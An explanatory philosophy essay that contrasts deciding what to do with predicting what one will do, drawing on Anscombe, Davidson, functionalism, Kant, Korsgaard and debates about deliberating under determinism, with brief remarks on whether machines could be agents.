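# The first-person standpoint of deliberation and functional accounts of agency

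## What is the difference between deciding what to do and predicting what one will do?

The philosophy of action is the study of what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to one. Much of it concerns deliberation, which is thinking aimed at settling what to do by weighing reasons for and against the options. Other people can explain or predict a deliberating person's choice, but she has to make it. Philosophers call her position the deliberative standpoint. Immanuel Kant and, more recently, Christine Korsgaard have held that taking up this standpoint is part of what makes a being an agent. Many decision theorists, philosophers of mind and computer scientists instead describe agents from the outside, as systems whose inner states cause their behaviour in regular ways. The two sides disagree about whether the outside description leaves anything out, which bears on whether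 a machine could be an agent.

Suppose a friend has asked Nadia to help her move house on Saturday, and Nadia hasn't replied yet. The practical question is whether to help, and the reasons for and against helping settle it. The friend helped Nadia last year and knows no one else with a van, but Nadia has a report to finish by Monday. Whether Nadia will help is a predictive question, which has to be settled by evidence. For example, a mutual acquaintance might point out that she has backed out of four of her last five promises of this kind, usually when she had a deadline.

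Some facts bear on both deciding and predicting. The report due on Monday is a reason for Nadia to stay at home and also a sign that she will. Her habit of backing out is good evidence that she won't turn up, but it is no reason for her not to. The fact that she has a van is a strong reason for her to help, but it is evidence about what she will do on Saturday only if she is the sort of person who would act on such a reason.

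Nadia can predict what she will do by looking at her own record, and her sister can advise her on what to do, so the difference does not lie in who is asking. But only Nadia can settle the question of what to do, by making up her mind. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call deliberation practical both because its subject is action and because it moves people directly to act. A finished forecast leaves the forecaster with a belief. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that forecasters also weigh reasons, namely reasons for belief, so it may be better to contrast two kinds of question than to contrast reasons with facts. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has developed this approach.

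A person can also answer the two questions differently. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who judges that he should go back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. He might know both that he ought to stop reading and that he won't. Philosophers disagree about whether he has finished deliberating. On a narrow view, practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, so his reasoning is complete and his failure comes afterwards. On broader views, it ends in an intention or in the action itself, so his reasoning is incomplete.

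### The shopper and the detective

The same English sentence can express either a prediction or a decision. Anscombe's example in *Intention* (1957) is "I am going to fail this exam". A nervous student who says this is estimating his chances, while a student who means to hand in a blank sheet to annoy his father is expressing an intention. The nervous student would support the statement with evidence, such as the revision he has not done, and the rebellious one would give a reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* points out that this way of distinguishing them relies on a contrast between evidence and reasons for action, which itself needs explaining.

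A later example in the book is more help. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his record, whereas the man's is in what he did, and he would not correct it by rewriting his list. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the man wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him. An intention and an order stand in the same relation to what happens, and a record stands in a different one. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) notes: the detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket.

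So if the acquaintance predicts that Nadia won't come on Saturday and she does, the prediction was wrong, but if Nadia decides to come and then forgets, the mistake is in what she did. The shopping example is limited, though, because it starts with a finished list. It leaves out why the man wanted butter, and if he changes his mind at the counter and buys margarine on purpose, nobody has made a mistake. The example distinguishes intending from recording, but to see what goes into forming an intention, one has to look at reasons.

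### Three senses of "reason"

People use the word "reason" both for considerations that bear on what to do and for whatever explains behaviour. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of someone who misses a lecture because he overslept. Oversleeping is a reason why he missed it but not a reason for which he missed it, since he did not consider the fact that he had overslept and decide on that basis to stay away. It is therefore only an explanatory reason, which is any fact that explains why something happened, whether or not that fact counted in favour of doing it.

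Suppose he was also coming down with flu and would have infected the front row. That was a normative reason to stay at home, meaning a consideration that counted in favour of doing so. But he was asleep, knew nothing about the flu, and would have been absent without it. In Sandis's variation, the person goes to his doctor because he is constantly oversleeping. The oversleeping is a motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which someone acted. It also counts in favour of the visit and explains it, so one fact fills all three roles.

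This is why talking of three kinds of thing can mislead. Jonathan Dancy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), treats "normative" and "motivating" as labels for two questions we can ask about a reason. The questions need separate answers even when someone acts deliberately. If the student skips next week's lecture because he wrongly believes the lecturer has cancelled it, he acts on the supposed cancellation. But his belief in the cancellation explains his absence, because the cancellation never happened and so cannot explain it. An earlier version of the entry gives an example with the same structure, in which Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place.

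A person deciding what to do looks for normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action. Predicting what a person will do requires knowing which considerations will actually move them, whether good or bad, and allowing for causes that aren't considerations for anyone, such as an alarm clock that fails to ring.

### Reasons as causes

The most influential account of how reasons connect with actions is the belief-desire model, which holds that an action is behaviour caused in the right way by a desire for an end and a belief about the means. Donald Davidson gave the model its standard form in a 1963 paper, the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to Davidson, whenever someone does something for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair the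 primary reason. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, social conventions and passing fancies. They need not involve any judgement of worth, since a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

Davidson's main example is a man who flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. He unknowingly alerts a prowler too. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's desire for light explains the action when it is described as flipping the switch, but not when it is described as alerting the prowler, so a primary reason explains an action only under a particular description.

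*Reasons, actions, and the will* recalls that in 1963 many philosophers thought a reason could not be a cause of anything. On their view, giving someone's reason makes sense of what he did by placing it in a familiar pattern. We understand why a driver raised his arm, for example, when we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but argued that it is not enough, because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the student who keeps oversleeping wants to be cured and thinks the doctor can help. He also wants a sick note to get out of an exam, and thinks the doctor will write one. He goes to the doctor. Either desire, with its belief, would make sense of the visit, but he may have gone only for the note. The pattern is the same whichever desire moved him, so it cannot be what makes the note his reason. Davidson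 proposed that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action, and that this is what the word "because" adds.

This is a challenge more than a proof. Davidson himself says that the best argument for a scheme like this is the lack of a satisfactory alternative, and some philosophers have since offered alternatives. Michael Thompson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys, argues that "because I want to make a salad" indicates how far along the speaker is in making the salad, rather than naming a mental state.

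An obvious objection to Davidson is that causation requires laws, and nobody knows a law that links wanting a sick note to visiting the doctor. He replied that we can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that would predict which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may use different concepts, perhaps those of neurology or physics. He added that what looks afterwards like *the* reason was often, for the agent at the time, one consideration among many. This matters for the two questions about Nadia, because it means that citing a desire and a belief can explain an action in hindsight, yet not let us predict it or describe how the agent weighed that desire against the others.

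### Defining a thing by what it does

Davidson's model concerns what must cause an action. It leaves open what makes something a belief or a desire, and functionalism is one answer to that question. A functional account defines a state or an agent by its causal role (what produces it and what it does), not by what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whether it works by a spring or by glue.

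Mental states have more complicated roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. In humans, the state with this role may be a kind of nerve activity. If a silicon state had the same role in a Martian or an android, then on this account the Martian or android would be in pain.

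Functionalists define beliefs and desires together. A belief that it will rain is a state that leads someone to carry an umbrella if they also want to stay dry. It can't simply be a tendency to carry an umbrella, because some people like getting wet. The definition mentions causes, effects and other states but doesn't specify what any of them consists of, so it can apply to a group or a machine as easily as to a brain. Suppose a company's sales figures rise and fall with the market, and the figures and the directors' targets jointly determine what the company does next. If the figures and targets are related in a way close enough to how beliefs and desires are related, a functionalist has no reason to deny that they are beliefs and desires merely because they are spread over several offices. Thomas Hobbes had already compared a commonwealth to a man, and a man to an automaton with springs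 and wheels, in 1651. We can find out whether a particular company or computer has states with the right roles only by examining it.

Functionalism and the belief-desire model together give a functional account of agency, on which an agent is anything with states that play the roles of belief and desire and that cause its behaviour in the right way. This account does not refer to a standpoint.

### Three claims about the practical question

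Objections to functional accounts of agency often run together three claims that need separate arguments.

The most modest claim is that someone who is deciding cannot replace the question of what to do with the question of what she will do. If Nadia looks at her record and tells her friend that she will probably back out, she has made a prediction but still has not decided whether to help. This claim is about what deciding involves, so someone who thinks that every decision has a complete causal explanation can accept it.

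A much stronger claim is that facing the practical question is a condition of agency, so that a being that never faces it never acts in the full sense. The example of Nadia's Saturday doesn't establish this. A cat stalking a bird seems to want the bird and to have some idea of how to get it. On the belief-desire model, this may be enough for action, even if the cat never weighs reasons. Anyone who makes deliberation a condition of agency has to explain what the cat's behaviour lacks.

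The remaining claim is that no functional account can capture what it is to face the practical question. One can reject this claim while accepting that deciding differs from predicting, and even that agency requires deliberation, because deliberating might itself be a causal role. Perhaps to deliberate is to be in a state that responds to considerations for and against the options and ends in an intention. If so, an engineer could in principle build something that deliberates. In Anscombe's example, a detective records what a shopper buys. The shopper cannot use this record as his shopping list, since a record of what he buys is no guide to what to buy. But the detective can also record that the man has a list, what is on it, and that he puts things in his basket because they are on it. Someone who thinks that functional accounts must fail needs a further argument that even a complete record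 of this kind would omit something about what it is for the man to be guided by his list.

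## Why might being an agent require a standpoint of deliberation?

The view that an agent must have a deliberative standpoint owes most to Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In the third part, Kant argues that a rational being can act only "under the idea of freedom", meaning that whenever it decides what to do, it has to regard the choice as its own to make.

Kant bases this on a claim about judgement. Suppose Nadia concludes that she ought to help her friend move because the friend knows no one else with a van. If she learned that a hypnotist had planted this conclusion, she could no longer regard it as her own judgement. In Kant's terms, she would attribute it to an impulse and not to her reason. Kant thinks deciding is like judging in this respect, because the will is reason applied to action. So Nadia can't make a decision while regarding it as the effect of something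 outside her will. Kant counts a person's own desires as outside her will, so she also can't regard her decision as the mere effect of wanting a quiet weekend.

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains how Kant gets from here to morality. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. Nothing outside a free will can impose a law on it, so it must have a law of its own. All we can know in advance about this law is that it holds universally, as any law does. Kant infers that the law of a free will is the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on maxims (policies of doing a certain thing for a certain purpose) that we could will as universal laws.

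None of this proves that anyone is free. According to Pereboom's *Kant on Free Will* (2025), Kant understands freedom as the power to act without earlier conditions causally determining how one uses that power. Kant holds that we can't establish that we have this power, or even that it is possible, but only that we can think of ourselves as having it without contradiction. Introspection can't establish it either because, as Korsgaard points out, through introspection we see one thought following another, and some cause other than our own reasoning might produce the sequence. Kant claims that a being that can't act except under the idea of freedom is "really free in a practical respect", meaning that the laws that would bind a free being bind this one too, just as if philosophers had proved its freedom.

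Tenenbaum, in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*, warns against reading Kant as indifferent to whether we are free. Kant writes in *Groundwork III* that if freedom contradicted natural necessity, we would have to give it up. Tenenbaum also thinks that "idea" in "the idea of freedom" means something close to "ideal". On this reading, acting under the idea of freedom means holding oneself to the standard of being moved by reason alone. Some beings could then think carefully about how to get what they want without ever acting under the idea of freedom. Kant's argument would apply only to deliberators whose reason can set their ends.

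### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures from 1992, begins with self-consciousness instead of with the will as a cause. Applied to Nadia, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human being can turn her attention to her own desires and so step back from them. Nadia notices that she wants to stay at home on Saturday.
2. Once she has stepped back, the desire no longer settles what to do.
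3. She therefore has to ask whether the desire is a reason to stay at home.
4. Answering commits her to a principle, for example that a person may put her own rest before a friend's request.
5. This principle expresses who she takes herself to be, because it is what she uses to choose among her desires.

Korsgaard calls this conception of oneself a practical identity, meaning a description under which a person values herself and finds her actions worth doing. Most people have many, such as being someone's friend or belonging to a religion. Practical identities also create obligations, because each forbids certain things. A psychiatrist, for instance, must not reveal what her patients tell her.

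Korsgaard writes that for a person deliberating between conflicting desires, it is "as if there were something over and above all of your desires" that chooses which one to act on. She admits that from outside, it may look as if the strongest desire determines what the person does. A person may treat a desire's strength as a reason to satisfy it, but that is different from the strength itself determining the action.

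The claim that noticing a desire stops it from settling what to do looks false as psychology, since a smoker can be fully aware of his craving and light a cigarette anyway. Korsgaard answers by distinguishing power from authority, a distinction she takes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. Reflection can't always make us do what we conclude we should, but we can't reach that conclusion without thinking that we ought to act on it. So the smoker's craving may determine what he does without answering his question about what to do.

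It is less clear that the question has to be about a desire. Nadia will probably think about her friend, the van and the report due on Monday, not about her own state of mind. The argument can allow for this if she asks of each consideration whether to treat it as a reason. Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, defines a reason as a ground of belief or action that the person has endorsed. Philosophers such as Thomas Scanlon and Derek Parfit think instead that there are reasons whether or not anyone endorses them, and that deliberating is a way of finding them. Korsgaard objects that it would be remarkable luck if creatures who need reasons happened to find them already there. But even if Scanlon and Parfit are right, Nadia still has to ask whether to treat each consideration as a reason. They disagree with Korsgaard about what makes an answer correct.

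On Korsgaard's view, deciding how to act commits an agent to a principle. In a passage quoted in *Agency and Responsibility*, she says that endorsing a way of acting now means endorsing it on every relevantly similar occasion. If each decision stood alone, nothing would distinguish a person who decides from a body moved by one desire after another. However, a steady set of desires would also produce consistent behaviour, so consistency can't be all that makes a decision the person's own. *Agency and Responsibility* objects that Korsgaard never clearly explains how a person originates an action.

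The requirement to have a principle is very easy to meet. Korsgaard argues that a reflective person can't be quite like a "wanton", Harry Frankfurt's term for a being that acts on whatever desire is strongest without caring which one it is. If a reflective person behaves like a wanton, he is treating the desire of the moment as a reason, which is itself a principle. She accepts that the argument so far is formal and doesn't settle which principle to have. A further test is whether one could will the maxim as a law. In an example she takes from Plato, a man refuses to return a weapon. His maxim passes if he refuses because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone, but fails if he refuses because he wants the weapon for himself.

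The move from principle to identity is the weakest part of the argument. It fits serious choices, where people say things like "I couldn't live with myself if I did that". But someone who picks tea over coffee because she likes tea doesn't seem to be expressing any conception of herself. One could reply that she is acting as the steward of her own interests, a role Korsgaard counts as a practical identity. But if every principle automatically brings an identity with it, talk of identity adds little to talk of principles.

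### A device that programs every thought

The best-known case for the view that deciding has its own standpoint comes from Korsgaard's (1989) *Morality as freedom*. A woman in an experiment knows that an electronic device in her brain will program everything she does today. The device works by determining what she thinks, rather than by moving her limbs directly. She gets up and decides to spend the morning working, but it immediately occurs to her that the device must have programmed this decision. She rebels and decides to go shopping, then realises that the device must have programmed that too.

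Korsgaard argues that guessing what the device will do "can only prevent you from making any decision". If the woman wants to do anything, she has to ignore the programming and make up her mind "just as if" she were free. Korsgaard thinks she could do this without believing that she is free, and even while believing that the device determines everything she does, though philosophers dispute whether that belief is compatible with deciding.

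Tenenbaum objects that even if a fact is irrelevant to a decision, it doesn't follow that one must decide as if it were false. Imagine someone who is convinced that no infinitely wise God made the world. This conviction won't help her decide whether to work this morning, so she ignores it, but that doesn't mean she decides as if God had made the world. A proof that she was free would also be no help in choosing between work and shopping, so the same argument would equally show that she must decide as if she were not free.

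He grants that the two cases differ, because determinism seems to threaten the idea that she has alternatives. A person who knows she can't win the New York Marathon can't deliberate about whether to win it. But he argues that this shows only that a deliberator must take her choice to be effective, meaning that what she does depends on what she decides. She needn't take it to be free. In the experiment, her choice seems effective, because the device works through her decisions. If it had made her decide to stay at home, she would have stayed at home.

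Korsgaard's more recent account contains a partial reply. The 2024 version requires a person to conceive of herself as active, since nothing she did while conceiving of herself as passive would count as acting. This separates the woman with the device from the person who doubts that God exists. The doubter can keep her doubt in mind and still decide in the ordinary way, whereas a woman who waited to see what the device would make her do would not be deciding. But it is hard to see what "active" means here beyond that her own thinking settles the matter, and Tenenbaum has already allowed for that.

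Tenenbaum also denies that the case could support morality, even if the woman did have to act as if she were free. Suppose he plays tennis against Roger Federer. To compete, he may have to play as if he could win. But he could rationally turn down a bet that paid him a million dollars if he won and cost him ten dollars if he lost, because he knows he will lose. Having to act as if something is true doesn't commit a person to everything that would follow if it were. So even if free beings are subject to the moral law, it doesn't follow that a being who must act as if it were free is too.

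### A fact about agents or about how things seem to them?

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard concedes to the observer that the strongest desire may actually determine what a person chooses. In her 1992 lectures, she also says that reflective consciousness doesn't prove that there is a self over and above one's desires. These concessions invite the reply that the deliberative standpoint is only an impression that agents have of themselves.

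Korsgaard argues that agents need to be unified in order to act. Suppose the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do, and each sent its own orders to the limbs. Because they share a body, neither would get anything done until they found a way to settle the disagreement. Korsgaard compares a person to a state. A group of people with a shared territory and history becomes a state by adopting procedures for making decisions and treating the results as binding. The state is real, even though it isn't an extra object behind the citizens.

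This is a good reply, and it suggests that the earlier concession went too far. If a person's "strongest" desire is the one she acts on, then it is true by definition that she acts on her strongest desire. If it is the one she feels most intensely, the claim is often false, because people who ask whether a desire is a reason sometimes conclude that it isn't and act accordingly. So the procedure by which a person decides what to do affects what happens, and it is a fact about her. But an observer can describe this procedure, just as a political scientist can describe how a state makes decisions and what its citizens do when they accept a decision as binding. The comparison with a state shows that an account of agency has to include something like a decision procedure, but it doesn't show that a functional account can't include one.

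John Broome treats many requirements of rationality as bans on combinations of attitudes, such as believing two things while denying what follows from them. In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard objects that this leaves out how thinking moves from one thought to the next. She imagines a chef who won't tell the cook to salt the mushrooms after frying them, because the cook might have added olives by mistake. The chef says only that the cook should either add salt or have added olives. Nobody could cook from such a recipe. A cook has to follow the instructions in order, and a person who reasons similarly has to follow a requirement, not just end up conforming to it. This is a problem for any functional account that describes only which states an agent is in at a given moment, but not for one that describes how each state leads to the next.

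### Animals, habits and unjustified actions

A cat stalking a bird doesn't ask whether its desire for the bird is a reason. Korsgaard says that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, and that "its desires are its will". But in her essay on personal identity, she says that a hunting animal knows what she is doing in a practical sense, although she is aware of the smell of her prey and the grass under her feet, not of her own activity. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, describes a common view that animals are agents but not rational agents. On this view, what a cat does is the cat's own doing, but the cat doesn't act for reasons. If this is right, the argument from reflection concerns the kind of agency that human beings have, and a being without a deliberative standpoint could still be an agent of a simpler kind.

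Creatures who can reflect also act from habit. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without considering whether to. Korsgaard observes that much of the time when people move, they are not thinking at all about the fact that they are moving. But by a reflective mind she means one whose structure makes thoughtfulness possible, not one that is always thoughtful. The driver can ask why he is braking, and stop braking if he finds no reason to do it, and that ability seems to be enough for agency. So the argument, at its most plausible, requires an agent to be able to take up the deliberative standpoint, but not to do so before every action.

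Silverstein raises the harder problem that people can deliberate without trying to work out what they have most reason to do. A man who knows that he should put down his mystery novel and go back to his conference paper can still wonder whether to do it. He has already settled what he has most reason to do, so he must be asking a different question. He may then go on reading without thinking that anything justifies it.

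One response is that acting for a reason has nothing to do with justification. Kieran Setiya imagines a man who runs out of his burning house and leaves his family inside. The man admits that the danger to himself didn't justify running away, but says that it was his reason for doing so. For Setiya, acting for a reason requires only that the man can explain what he is doing in this way. Silverstein rejects this because we criticise the man for acting on a bad reason, which makes sense only if he can respond to how good or bad his reasons are. Setiya can't explain why every creature we know of that acts for reasons is also open to this sort of criticism. Silverstein contrasts the man with someone who has an extreme fear of fire and runs for the exit when the alarm goes off. The alarm is a reason to leave, but she isn't responding to it as a reason, so we attribute her flight to the fear and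 not to her.

Silverstein prefers David Velleman's proposal that a person can respond to a consideration's justifying force without thinking of the consideration as justifying anything, just as someone can think about Superman while knowing him only as Clark Kent. The proposal works only if a reason's justifying force is identical to some property that we can describe in non-normative terms, and many philosophers deny that there is such a property. They must either say that people always see some justification in what they do for a reason, or agree with Setiya that acting for a reason doesn't involve responding to its justifying force.

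If Silverstein is right, an agent has to be sensitive to reasons but need not ask whether anything is a reason. This requirement is weaker than Korsgaard's and easier for a functional account to meet, since an observer could describe what the agent responds to without using the word "reason".

### Self-constitution and the shmagent

Korsgaard also uses the argument to show that certain standards bind every agent. She is a constitutivist, which means she thinks these standards bind agents because being an agent consists in meeting them to some degree. A house, by comparison, is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever its owner thinks. Korsgaard holds that an action, similarly, has to be effective and has to be the agent's own. A person makes her actions effective by taking the means to her ends, and makes them her own by acting on principles she has chosen. In doing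 so, she turns herself into a single agent instead of a collection of competing desires, a process Korsgaard calls self-constitution.

Korsgaard thinks that even taking the means to an end requires a standpoint of deliberation. Wanting to be healthy may cause a person to want to exercise, but it gives her no reason to exercise unless she has made health her end. People want many things they don't intend to pursue. If Korsgaard is right, the desire and the belief about means in the belief-desire model are not enough for reasoning about means. Defenders of the model could add intentions as states with their own causal role, but they would then have to explain what it is for a person to adopt an end.

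The most discussed objection to constitutivism comes from Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a "shmagent", which resembles an agent but has no interest in constituting itself. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that its behavior isn't action, it can answer that it is happy without action and ask why it should be an agent. Similarly, a man who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but that gives him no reason to aim at checkmate unless he has a reason to play chess. Enoch concludes that standards can't get their authority just from being constitutive of agency.

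Some constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. This reply isn't convincing by itself, since a prisoner made to play chess all day might still have no reason to play well. Silverstein defends constitutivism in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), but he thinks philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from, which in his view doesn't depend on agency validating itself.

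Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, answers more directly that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, someone who has made a promise seems to have a reason to keep it, whether or not she had any reason to make it. I think this is the best reply because it removes the need for the extra reason Enoch asks for.

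 It doesn't show that agency has the features Korsgaard describes, which constitutivists still have to establish.

The shmagent is also a problem for using constitutivism to decide which beings are agents. If it pursues goals and changes its plans when they fail, many people would call it an agent. Korsgaard's standards would then apply to one kind of agent, and a being that doesn't meet them could still be an agent.

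### Where obligations come from

Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, argues that Korsgaard relies too heavily on the first-person standpoint to explain morality. Suppose Nadia promises to help a friend move a sofa, then leaves her on the pavement with it. Korsgaard traces obligations to what a person's identity forbids, which suggests that breaking the promise is wrong because it damages Nadia's integrity. Bagnoli replies that it is wrong mainly because of what it does to the friend. If Nadia can hardly stand herself afterwards, this shows that the obligation has authority for her, but not that it comes from her.

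Bagnoli adds that endorsing a desire is neither sufficient nor necessary for a moral obligation. It isn't sufficient because endorsement only turns a desire into a reason the person accepts, and someone could endorse a cruel desire. Frankfurt thinks people make desires their own by endorsing them, but he doesn't think this commits them to morality. Endorsement also wouldn't be necessary if Korsgaard could show that moral standards are part of what it is to be a rational agent, because they would then bind Nadia whether or not she endorsed them.

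Korsgaard does try to explain why other people's reasons should matter to an agent. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, because it is the source of those reasons. Critics object that something can be a condition of valuing without being valuable itself. According to Bagnoli, Korsgaard now makes the more modest claim that in valuing anything, we express a value that we already place on ourselves. This still doesn't explain why Nadia should value her friend's humanity as well as her own. In the 1992 lectures, Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone doesn't require Nadia to do so, and appeals to Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no private language. If reasons are like meanings, they aren't private either, and the friend's reasons can count directly as reasons for Nadia.

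Bagnoli is sympathetic to the idea that people construct reasons they can share, and finds it elsewhere in Korsgaard's work. That idea counts against making a single person's reflection the source of obligation, but not against the view that agents have to deliberate, since Nadia still has to decide what to do about her friend's request, wherever its claim on her comes from.

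## What can someone believe about a choice while still making it?

Nadia still has to decide whether to help her friend move. Suppose she believes that the distant past and the laws of nature already determine what she will do on Saturday. Or suppose she knows she has backed out of four promises in five, and thinks there is an 80% chance she will back out of this one too. An observer could easily believe either. But some philosophers argue that nobody can rationally deliberate while believing in determinism, and some decision theorists argue that a person shouldn't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between.

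### Does a determinist who deliberates contradict herself?

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at every other time. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, discusses an argument against determinists who deliberate, which he finds in Carl Ginet and Richard Taylor:

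1. Someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and that she can do B.
2. If determinism is true, she can do only what she will in fact do.
3. So a determinist who understands her own view believes that she can't do both A and B, even taken separately.
4. Her beliefs therefore contradict each other, and her deliberation isn't rational.

"Rational" here means only that the beliefs that bear on someone's deliberation don't conflict. Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, gives the example of Billy, who knows that he can't fly to Mars. If Billy deliberates about whether to fly there, he commits himself to thinking that he might be able to, which conflicts with what he knows.

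Determinists do make decisions. Caruso reports that he chose his clothes one morning by considering the weather and whom he might see, while believing that causes beyond his control determined his choice. He says he is more certain of this than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. But his opponents can agree that he chose his clothes and still insist that his beliefs were inconsistent at the time. To answer them, he has to show that deliberating doesn't require the belief described in the argument's first step.

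Two examples seem to show that someone can't deliberate between options while believing that only one is open to her, even if she doesn't know which. Peter van Inwagen imagines a person in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she has no idea which is which. She can deliberate about which handle to try, but it seems that she can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Richard Taylor imagines a soldier who knows that his superiors have posted an order about carrying arms and that he will have no choice but to obey it. He hasn't read it yet, so he can wonder whether he will be carrying a weapon today, but he can't deliberate about whether to carry one.

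Neither of them knows what will happen, so not knowing what one will do isn't enough for deliberation. Taylor and van Inwagen conclude that one must also believe one can take either option. This seems to be a problem for determinists, who think every choice is like the room with two doors, in that all the options but one are closed and they don't know which one is open.

### What makes an option open?

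Hilary Bok begins her answer, in *Freedom and Responsibility* (1999), by distinguishing practical reasoning from the theoretical reasoning that looks for the causes of events. According to Bezuidenhout's (2000) review of the book, Bok thinks that a person's alternatives, for the purposes of practical reasoning, are all the things they would do if they chose to. Nadia would help if she chose to, and would stay at home if she chose that instead. Both statements can be true even if determinism is true and it is certain which she will choose. When she treats the question as open, she is recognising that what she does is up to her, not expressing a belief about physics.

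Bok's account also gives the right result for the room with two doors. The person inside wouldn't leave by the locked door even if she chose to, so leaving by that door isn't one of her alternatives. Someone with a terror of spiders is a harder case for accounts of this kind. She would pick up a spider if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose it. Bok's definition of freedom partly answers this case, because it also requires a person to be "capable of determining her actions through practical reasoning", and a phobia may take away that capacity when it comes to spiders.

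Derk Pereboom, whose conditions Caruso adopts, thinks a deliberator's beliefs must meet two conditions. First, for each option, she must not be certain that she will take it or certain that she won't, and she must not believe that anything she is treating as settled rules it out. Second, she must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge an option best, she would, under normal conditions, take that option as a result.

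The person in the room meets the condition about knowledge, since she doesn't know which door she will leave by. But she can't believe that she would leave by whichever door she judged best. The soldier likewise can't believe that his judgement will affect whether he carries a weapon. A determinist choosing what to wear can believe that her judgement will affect what she puts on, and she will usually be right. Nadia's thinking has no influence on which door someone locked. But if determinism rules out her staying at home on Saturday, it may do so through her deliberation, because she will think about her friend and decide to help. This sharpens Tenenbaum's claim that a deliberator must take her choice to be effective.

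The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for weakness of will, like that of the man with the mystery novel. Cohen describes a millionaire who suspects she will give less to charity than she ought to, but who can still deliberate about how much to give. Requiring deliberators to believe that they will certainly do what they judge best would be too strict.

In Dana Nelkin's version of the condition, a deliberator must see her deliberation as explaining why she takes one alternative rather than another, such as ordering a salad instead of an appetizer. Nelkin develops an idea from Daniel Dennett, who says that a deterministic robot has a real opportunity when it has information about a situation in which the outcome of its deliberation will be decisive. These conditions don't require gaps in the chain of causes, so a determinist can meet them without contradicting herself.

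### Betty and the two buttons

Cohen offers a counterexample to all these accounts. Betty can press one of two buttons. The left gives her $1,000, which would help with her debts, and the right gives $1,000 to Oxfam. She doesn't know which she will press, because she is often selfish but not always. She also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly make her either more selfish, so that she decides on the left button, or less selfish, so that she decides on the right. They won't alter her judgement about which button she has most reason to press.

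Cohen argues that Betty can't rationally deliberate, even though she meets every condition that Bok's successors have proposed. He compares her to Alex, who is watching a billiards match live on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, one ball will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, another will. Alex knows he can't influence the player, so he can't deliberate about which ball to allow into the pocket. Cohen generalises that someone can't rationally deliberate about whether to let an event happen if she believes that another agent will do one of two things, that one is sufficient for the event and the other for its not happening, and that she can't influence which the agent does. Betty believes all this about the neuroscientists, where the event is her pressing the left button.

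Cohen then changes the story in stages. Betty might instead believe that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life, that her community's training fixed how she would reason, or simply that determinism is true and she had a normal upbringing. He sees no difference between these beliefs that could affect whether she can deliberate. He concludes that in each case the obstacle is her belief that factors beyond her control determine whatever she does.

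Some philosophers would reply that the neuroscientists' intentions make the difference. Cohen finds this hard to believe. It would be strange if Betty could suddenly deliberate because she thought the neuroscientists were zombies, who lack consciousness and so have no conscious intentions. Caruso also rejects the reply, and argues that Betty can deliberate in all four cases. Alex has no part in what happens to the billiard balls, but Betty presses a button as a result of her own decision, and the causes of her action pass through her. Caruso proposes that this is all the influence a deliberator needs to think she has.

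Cohen anticipated this. He agrees that one could add an exception to his principle for events that involve the person's own decision, but he considers the exception ad hoc and expects a stalemate. Caruso reasonably answers that it isn't ad hoc to treat a person's decisions differently from a billiards match she is watching on television. He adds that deliberation may need less control than moral responsibility. He thinks determinism would prevent people from deserving blame or praise, but not from deliberating. Cohen thinks the same kind of control matters for both.

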